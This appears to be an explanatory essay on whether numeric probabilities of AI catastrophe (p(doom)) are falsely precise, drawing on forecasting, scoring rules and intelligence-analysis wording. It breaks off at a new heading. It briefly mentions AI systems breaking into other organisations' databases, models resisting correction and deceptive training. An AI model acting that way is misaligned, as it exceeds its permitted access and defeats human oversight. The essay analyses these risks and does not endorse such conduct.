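# The false-precision objection to numeric probabilities of AI catastrophe

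## The numbers given for AI catastrophe and the kind of probability they state

People who build, study or warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often give a percentage chance that it will kill everyone or cause a disaster on a comparable scale. This percentage is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Insiders long used the term half in jest. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, recalled a workshop near San Francisco where the icebreaker was to give one's name and p(doom). By autumn 2026, newspaper columnists were arguing about p(doom). The false-precision objection is that a figure such as 15% looks like a measurement but comes from guesswork. To judge this objection, readers need to know which event each number refers to and what kind of probability it is. Here, "AI figure" means any probability that someone has stated for an AI-caused catastrophe or for human extinction.

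### Six figures from 2025 and 2026

The most debated number about AI in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026) took the post as his starting point in *The problem with P(doom)*. Shendruk (2026) quoted it in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but a few lines later gave its deadline as 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

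Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has repeated the range 10–20% for years, but not always for the same event. In an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, he applied it to human extinction within the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. In another interview, which Fortune covered, he gave the same range for the chance that AI systems take control away from people, which humanity might survive. He told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes this remark alongside the estimates of other well-known figures in AI. Hinton told the Guardian that he uses the number to convey that the risk is serious, not to make a prediction, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling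 over.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a public event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". As quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), his remark had no deadline and no definition of "badly". A year later, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

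Surveys define the event more precisely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from experts in industry, academia and policy. It had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about an AI-caused catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. The institute also puts a similar question to four leading AI models and publishes the median of their answers.

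*Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*, a separate study conducted in late 2025, set a much lower bar for catastrophe. It was a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reported the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk separately and put 18 of them above 10%, but the table gives only the highest figure.

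| Who and when | Event | Deadline | AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | about 2036 | more than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | "coming decades" | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | none | 25% |
| Median LEAP expert, May–June 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
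| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause harm above the Delphi threshold | 2030 | 21.5% |

The estimates differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. The Delphi experts' 21.5% and the LEAP experts' 0.3% are both for 2030, but $100 billion in losses would meet the Delphi definition, while LEAP's requires about 800 million deaths. The estimates also depend on assumptions about AI progress. LEAP's 2% for 2050 came from a question that specified no scenario. The median expert gave 1% when the question specified slow progress up to 2030 and 5% when it specified rapid progress.

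Some people in the field won't give a number. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, declined when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). An online post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, includes his reasons. He was not particularly confident in his answer, and he thought that routinely asking people for a quick number makes such numbers look more important than they are. Others describe the risk without percentages but don't refuse outright to give one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

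### Frequency and credence

If someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of 400 white balls and 600 black ones, putting it back each time, about 60% of the draws will be black. That 60% is a frequency, which can be checked by counting draws. A 45% probability that people will land on Mars before 2050 is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. It can't be checked by counting, because the years to 2050 can't be repeated. Both examples come from *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which Scott Alexander defends probabilities of the second kind.

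Nearly every figure for AI catastrophe is a credence because there are no past cases to count. Gold (2026) complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a record of predicting one. That alone does not make the chance small, since, as Marcus pointed out, being unable to estimate a danger is no protection from it. Frequencies can still inform the estimate. Alexander starts from the observation that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which argues for a low number, and then moves up because AI seems likelier to do so than an ordinary invention. How far to move up is a matter of judgement, so the result is still a credence. The median of several hundred credences in a survey likewise summarises what a group believes, not how often catastrophes happen.

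The standard argument that a one-off event can have a probability in this sense is based on betting. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if people land on Mars before 2050 and nothing otherwise. A person who would buy or sell that ticket at 45p, but not buy at a higher price or sell at a lower one, has a credence of 0.45 in the landing. Suppose the same person would also pay 65p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is no landing. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so the two together cost £1.10 and return £1, a loss of 10p either way. A person is safe from such a loss only if their credences in an event and in its opposite add up to 1. Similar bets yield the other rules of probability, and philosophers call credences that obey the rules coherent. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s, and it does not require the event to be repeatable.

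The Dutch book argument shows only that a person's credences should be consistent with one another, not which credences are accurate. Amodei gave 25% to things going very badly and 75% to their going very well, but 1% and 99% would have been just as coherent. The argument also assumes that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Someone who would buy a ticket at 5p but sell only at 20p is exposed to no sure loss, and has no single credence either. And a ticket on human extinction is worthless, since nobody would be around to cash it. A comparison works better than a bet for that event. Someone who judges extinction about as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are black has a credence of about 0.1.

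Alexander defends these numbers on more practical grounds. In his example, Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, tells a client that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would give a similar number, and the estimate would rise or fall appropriately with the news. Over the years, an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who used random numbers. Alexander argues that a number with these properties behaves exactly as the chance of the event should, and that refusing to call it a probability is a quibble about words. He applies the same argument to the 20% chance he gave of AI destroying all humans before 2100, but concedes that people hold such probabilities more lightly than those about impeachment.

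The defence is weaker when extended to extinction. Samotsvety's 17% for impeachment is special largely because of the team's record on earlier questions that have since been resolved, and the profits of people who acted on its forecasts. No such record exists for extinction. The defence does establish that "20% by 2100" is a meaningful statement about what Alexander believes, but it would take separate evidence to show that 20% has the other virtues of Samotsvety's number.

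He also answers the suspicion that anyone who states a probability must be claiming to know a lot. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin suspected of bias toward an unknown side. The credence is the same even though less is known about the second coin, because a credence describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence supports that judgment. By this reading, Hubinger's "more than 10%" is not a claim of expertise, though many readers will take it as one.

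### Scoring forecasts

Samotsvety's first virtue was calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Calibration can be measured by counting even when the events don't repeat, because a forecaster can make many forecasts. For example, a hypothetical forecaster could make 140 forecasts on unrelated questions.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
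|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated in the first three rows but overconfident in the last, where 18 of the 20 events should have happened and only 14 did. No single forecast could have shown this, since an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, dislikes the exchange of p(doom) numbers partly on these grounds. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that most people have not had the elementary calibration training they would need to express such a number meaningfully.

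A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. If it rains on 3 days out of 10, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of forecasts, it is the average of those squares, and lower is better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Over the ten days, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. One who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry day averages 0.01, despite being slightly underconfident.

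The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who says 20% when the true chance is 10% has an expected score 0.01 worse than one who says 10%.

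Forecasts can be scored only after the question resolves, which requires a deadline and wording exact enough for strangers to agree on the answer. Such wording is hard to write. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count because the models were already out. In the online discussion of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a reader asked whether the Chinese company DeepSeek's effect on the tech sector, on the order of $1 trillion, would count as an AI disaster. One of the questions being compared had a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, and its criteria did not explicitly rule the case out.

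The AI figures in the first table meet this standard to different degrees. Amodei's cannot be resolved as he stated it. LEAP's can be, in principle, because a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave 90% to record it, and its first deadline is only four years away. Hubinger's can be resolved in one direction. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered forecasting tournaments, held pundits accountable by fixing a measurable event and a date and then waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the event is human extinction. If people are still alive in late 2036, a forecast of 10% will score 0.01 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. One lucky decade could produce that gap even if 10% had been the better estimate.

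## What the charge of false precision claims

Critics who call probabilities of AI catastrophe falsely precise make at least five separate claims, one of which is that forecasts of extinction are hard to score. A probability can be open to one of these criticisms but not another.

| Claim | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Excess digits | A stated figure sets one value apart from its neighbours. The speaker can't tell those values apart. | The figure should be rounder. |
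| Implied evidence | Listeners take a number as a sign of data or a method. The speaker has neither. | The number misleads people about its basis, even if it matches what the speaker believes. |
| No correction | A claim is about the world only if some observation could show it to be wrong. No observation could do that to an AI figure. | The figure says nothing about the world. |
| No single number | One figure reports a belief correctly only if the belief has one value. Beliefs about AI catastrophe are spread over a range, or have no definite value at all. | The figure misreports the belief. |
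| Bad decisions | People who act on AI figures treat them as reliable. The figures are unreliable. | People would decide better without them. |

### How 15% fares

In August 2026 the blogger Liam Robins announced a p(doom) of 17.42%, up from 3.38% a year earlier. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) shows how he calculated it. Robins put probabilities on eleven claims that would contradict the case for doom, for example that human-level AI is not coming soon, and combined them into a 42.22% chance of doom. He then averaged this with 0.88%, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He gave their forecast 60% of the weight and his own 40%, which produced 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42. He called the 60% "largely arbitrary". A weight of 50% would have produced 21.55%, and 70% would have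 produced 13.28%. The arithmetic is correct, but Robins had no grounds for preferring 17.42% to 17% or even 15%, and he wrote that his error bars were wide.

A plain 15% has no such excess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as 15% and considered herself an optimist because the number was so low. Few listeners would have thought she had ruled out 14%.

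Her number may still have suggested evidence that she lacked. Linguists call this an implicature, something listeners infer from how a speaker puts a point, beyond its literal meaning. If a colleague says the train leaves at 9:07, people assume the colleague has seen a timetable. A percentage for human extinction may likewise lead them to assume that a model produced it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

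Speakers can cancel the implication that a precise number is a precise estimate. The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom Marcus quotes, put the probability of doom at 19% but told her audience not to listen to the number very much, because she might change it the next day. The figure may still be too precise, but her warning made it hard to mistake for a measurement.

Another form of the charge is that nobody's belief is a single number. Suppose someone finds five stories about AI equally plausible, and the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% or 55% depending on which story is true. The average is 15%, and stating 15% gives the person the best expected Brier score. But the median is 5%, and four of the five values are below 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a note that scoring rules reward the mean of a forecaster's range, while the median may be closer to what people ordinarily call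 a true belief. A defender can answer that this person does have a single credence, since equal weights on the five stories imply 15%. The claim has more force against a figure from someone who can't weight the stories at all. Some philosophers say such a person has an imprecise credence, which is a range or set of probabilities rather than one number.

Saying "about 15%" addresses only the exactness of the digits. No outcome will correct the figure, and people may still assume that it came from a model. It also misdescribes a belief that ranges from 1% to 55%, because "about 15%" excludes both ends. An official who wants a number for a cost-benefit calculation will enter 15% with or without the "about".

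Whether that calculation does harm depends on how the official would have decided without it. Scott Alexander once argued that using made-up statistics can be better than making up the decision itself. The blogger titotal replies in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that an invented number will probably be a bad one, and concludes that estimates of extinction risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using estimates of AI risk in public policy.

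### The complaint in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts were arguing about false precision well before anyone was asked for a probability of AI catastrophe. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Mark Lowenthal's *Intelligence: From Secrets to Policy* as arguably the most important textbook in the field. In the 2006 edition, Lowenthal warned that numeric probabilities risk conveying "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answered that the analyst is relying on gut feeling.

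Lowenthal combined two complaints, that analysts can't tell 60% from 70% and that the numbers hide the analysts' reliance on intuition. His question also has a better answer than he allowed, because a higher credence expresses greater conviction. That conviction is worth reporting if events that analysts give 70% happen more often than events they give 60%, which anyone with enough resolved forecasts can check.

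A year later, the US intelligence agencies gave an official version of the complaint in the National Intelligence Council's *The Iraq Estimate*, which set out the key judgments of a January 2007 assessment of Iraq's stability. On a page explaining its terms, the council wrote that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and it instead offered a chart that ranked phrases by likelihood. It also rated its confidence in its judgments as high, moderate or low, according to the scope and quality of the information behind them.

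This is almost purely the implied-evidence claim. The council described its judgments of likelihood as reflecting the agencies' "sense of the probability" of an event, so it did not deny that analysts have probabilities in mind. It was also willing to make strong forecasts, such as that a rapid withdrawal of coalition forces "almost certainly" would lead to a significant increase in sectarian conflict. It objected only to the impression a number would give, so it put the information about evidence on a separate scale. Someone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe could do the same by stating 15% and adding that they have low confidence in that figure.

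The wider doubt is much older. Friedman and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who held that probabilities have "no real value" unless they come from large amounts of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that some matters offer "no scientific basis" for calculating a probability. Scribner likewise wrote in September 2026 that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity. Friedman and colleagues also cite Aristotle's advice to seek only as much exactness as a subject allows. They reply that this advice leaves open how much exactness a given subject allows, which they consider an empirical question.

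### Precision, accuracy, calibration and confidence

Precision is how finely a statement divides the possibilities, regardless of whether the statement is right. Friedman and colleagues measure it by how many bins a way of expressing probability divides the scale from 0 to 100% into. Whole percentages give 101 bins, the phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend give seven, and the confidence levels give three.

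In an example from titotal, modesty makes an estimate less accurate. A man called Ed is unexpectedly asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about supervolcanoes and thinks that 99% confidence in no eruption would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. "Around 5%" would be no more accurate, while "less than 1%" would be correct, though vaguer than either.

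Calibration is easily confused with precision, because a calibrated forecaster's decimals seem trustworthy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives only round figures such as 20% and 30%, and someone adds a small random amount to each forecast, so that one 20% becomes 19.63% and another becomes 20.41%. Events given forecasts near 20% still happen about 20% of the time, and an observer would need tens of thousands of forecasts to notice the change. The forecaster's record is still a good reason to trust the 20%, but the decimals are noise.

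Intelligence agencies use "confidence" to mean how sound the basis for a judgment is. A 2017 US assessment gave confidence levels in place of probabilities when it concluded that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 presidential election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI held this conclusion with high confidence and the National Security Agency with moderate confidence. Friedman and colleagues note that the report included a guide to fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the conclusion less likely or the evidence for it weaker. A percentage alone would have left them just as unsure about the strength of the evidence.

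### Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes to a number

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities in principle. In 2024 they objected that nobody had justified the particular AI figures in the policy debate. They argued that a forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic can reason from past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgment.

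Reasoning from past cases requires a reference class, the set of cases an analyst uses to estimate how often an event happens. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers, and its choice of dataset might change the estimate by, say, 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock noted that when Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, a forecaster could have classed its exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can learn from these cases whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

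Even an estimate based on many cases can deserve little trust. titotal describes a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the frequency of attacks falls with the number of deaths along a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

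Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the problem is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one obviously correct reference class. This makes their conclusion about AI too strong, because if reference classes fit gradually less well from coin tosses to car accidents to politics to AI, the support for a figure should also weaken gradually. Alexander's observation that most technologies have not destroyed the world is still a reason to start with a low probability, even though it can't help anyone choose between 5% and 15%.

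An example of the theoretical route comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. The suspect is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody knows which bust holds it, but everything else about the suspect's behaviour is predictable, so Holmes could have said 66.67% without false precision.

Astronomers can estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact from evidence. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency lets them estimate how often much larger ones happen. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and collapse agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and governance.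 Several researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's. Their estimates rest on much shakier assumptions than the asteroid ones and don't address whether humans would lose control of the AI.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026; published in a journal in 2025), describes four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of four numbers, each the chance that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone with no idea about any of these chances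 might put each at 50%, which gives a probability of doom of 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts from the same ignorance and reaches very different answers by redescribing the possibilities:

- Some methods of overseeing AI depend on well-behaved AI, so they are useless once alignment has failed. If half of the methods are like this, oversight's chance of working drops from 50% to 25%, and doom becomes 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%.
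- If oversight has three equally likely forms and the earlier failures have ruled out two of them, doom becomes about 10.4%.
- If there is one further route to survival that nobody has thought of, and it too has a 50% chance, the original 6.25% falls to about 3.1%.
- With four unknown routes, it falls to 0.39%.

By the same arithmetic, ten unknown routes would lower the figure to about 0.006%. Nobody can say how many unknown routes there are, so Grossi doubts that a number or a range for the probability of doom is justified. At most, someone could give a number conditional on an assumption about those routes.

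The calculation is damaging for any figure that comes from assigning equal probabilities in the absence of evidence, a principle that Grossi himself calls controversial. It does less damage to a figure whose author has reasons for the number at each step, because those reasons still apply when someone changes the list. However, multiplying the steps can also produce a bad estimate. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. titotal suspects that the stages were correlated, so that a candidate strong enough to survive one was more likely to survive the next.

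Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if neither past cases nor theory can support a probability estimate, what remains is "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, in which few of the participants' written reasons involved a quantitative model. Some were closer to casual speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. In their view, a forecaster's good record on other subjects doesn't help much, since nobody would prepare for aliens to land within a year because a successful election forecaster predicted it without evidence. They also present a calculation meant to show that ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks.

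Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object when someone gives a number and no reasons. But they also describe subjective estimation as a way for forecasters to avoid explaining their reasoning, which may draw on past cases, theory or both. In that case the number is as well supported as the reasoning, but readers can't see how well supported that is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that forecasters publish a clear explanation of their process and evidence along with the forecast, which fits this reading better than their slogan does.

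### Whether evidence can support a figure that no outcome will test

The Cosmos Institute's undated essay *Not Even Wrong* makes a more radical case. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before their sixth birthday. Had he doubled the number, the records would have exposed the mistake. Hospital data would likewise have exposed the error of an epidemiologist who, in early 2020, put the death rate from COVID-19 infections at 10% instead of 1%. The essay argues that no data could do the same for someone who raised a p(doom) from 5% to 7.5%. Even 50% and 95% are equally coherent, in its view, and no observation can settle which is right. It concludes that such a number can't be wrong about the world and therefore carries no information about it.

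The essay supports this with an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A 40-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and the statistics alone don't determine which rate is the smoker's own. This is the reference class problem, and it had long troubled people who define probability as frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects every other interpretation of probability, including probability as credence. The Cosmos Institute applies this to extinction by AI, which could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability.

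If Hájek is right, though, the problem isn't special to AI. A ceasefire also belongs to many reference classes, yet the institute accepts that a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful. A single outcome wouldn't refute that forecast, since 17% is compatible with both war and peace. The reason to trust it, as with Samotsvety's 17% for impeachment, is the forecaster's record on other questions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) reaches a related conclusion, that making many statistical predictions at once reduces the reference class problem but doesn't solve it for any one case. So the institute's argument against AI figures has to rest on the lack of comparable forecasts.

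Although people can't check a probability of AI catastrophe against its outcome, evidence can still support it beforehand. A commenter on *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. The inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit see a Moon-sized one heading straight for them. They have no past impacts to count, and nobody will be left to score their forecast if it comes true. Their physics still supports a very high probability of extinction, and an inhabitant who said 1% would be ignoring the evidence.

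The post's author accepts the meteor case but thinks AI is different, because the aliens agree on how meteors behave, while people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds on a hypothesis after an observation should equal their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Suppose one person gives 10% to a theory on which AI ends in disaster and another gives 90%. If an uneventful year is equally probable under that theory and its rival, the ratio is 1, and after such a year the two people should still hold 10% and 90%. An observation nine times as probable under the disaster theory as under its rival would move them to 50% and about 99%.

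The question is whether people can make observations that some rival theories predict better than others. An uneventful year does little to separate the theories, but the Cosmos Institute itself lists better candidates. Researchers can test whether certain ways of training produce deceptive AI, or whether models beyond some level of ability resist correction. The institute praises this work because its claims can be shown to be false. It also insists that no model connects such results to a probability of extinction. That is a good reason to keep the figure rough, but if the results have any bearing on extinction, they still favour some credences over others. Robins changed his numbers partly for this kind of reason. He lowered his credence that greater intelligence brings moral goodness after AI systems took actions that they themselves described as wrong, including breaking into other organisations'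 databases.

According to the LessWrong post, a further obstacle is that people may draw opposite lessons from the same events. Robins became somewhat more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous AI in time, because several alarming incidents had led companies and officials to act. Someone else could see those incidents only as proof that control is failing. The post proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that would have to precede catastrophe, and on which way it should move everyone's estimate if it occurs. If they can do that, their present stalemate comes from the state of the argument and could end before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen.

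The institute's conclusion that a p(doom) contains no information about the world is therefore too strong. Its argument does show that nobody will learn from the outcome whether 15% was a better estimate than 5%, and the evidence so far may be too weak to choose between them.

Marcus wrote that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction." He disagrees with people who dismiss a risk because nobody can estimate it, and compares AI with synthetic biology, which calls for precautions even though nobody can say with any precision how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

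Marcus is right about that inference, but the most thorough critics of AI figures don't make it. The Cosmos Institute says explicitly that AI risk deserves attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk levels. Marcus's reply also doesn't justify the figures, because ignorance doesn't support a high number any more than a low one. Ed had no evidence that Yellowstone was dangerous, and he got to 5% by treating his own ignorance as if it were a property of the volcano.

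## What people understand by probability words and by numbers

People who think 15% is too exact for the chance of an AI catastrophe usually use a phrase instead, such as "unlikely" or "a real risk". The phrase is an improvement only if listeners understand it about as well as they would have understood the number.

In early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, expected people to take this as "not too good", but President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed, and in 1977 Gray still regretted not insisting on figures. Friedman and colleagues recount the episode, drawing on Peter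 Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion.

The wording of the report makes Kennedy's mistake easier to understand. In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success. They gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", which they said would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. A hurried reader could easily apply the favorable assessment of the landing to the overthrow of Castro as well.

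A percentage might not have stopped the invasion. According to a *Memorandum for the Record* in the same series, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said afterwards that the chiefs had considered the plan marginal but had still thought its chances good enough to go ahead. A 30% chance can be worth taking, but Kennedy could hardly have mistaken it for favourable odds.

### Kent's table and the official scales

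Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had run into the same problem ten years before the Bay of Pigs, as he described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds that meant. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest something in between.

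Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the meanings of such phrases. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon saw that their evidence couldn't support such sharp distinctions and that readers would never recover them from the words. So they started again from the numbers and kept five phrases:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
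- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it, as in "serious possibility." Under their rule, someone who thinks no AI figure is justified can consistently say only that a catastrophe is possible. Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk" is the sort of phrase Kent wanted to eliminate, because it hints at odds without giving any.

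Kent called the colleagues who resisted this "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision", which is the false-precision objection applied to words. Kent thought the poets were fudging by using phrases like "may well" to suggest odds that the evidence didn't justify stating. He admitted, unhappily, that his readers probably included as many poets, who would miss his carefully chosen meanings. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey from the same period that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

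Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary, but intelligence agencies accepted the idea after the intelligence failure that led to the Iraq war of 2003. According to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), virtually all of them adopted a verbal probability scale, an official list of phrases with a numeric range for each. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own scale. The US and IPCC ranges below come from *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), and the NATO ranges come from *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

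| Phrase | US Directive 203 | NATO (2016) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "remote" or "almost no chance" | 1–5% | – | – |
| "very unlikely" (NATO: "highly unlikely") | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| "unlikely" | 20–45% | 10–40% | under 33% |
| "likely" | 55–80% | 60–90% | over 66% |
| "very likely" (NATO: "highly likely") | 80–95% | over 90% | over 90% |

Even close allies use different scales. When Ho and colleagues compared the US scale with that of British Defence Intelligence, every phrase had a different range. "Unlikely" meant 15–20% in Britain and 20–45% in the US, so the ranges met only at 20%. The British scale also had gaps, with no phrase for 85–90%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

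### How readers translate the phrases

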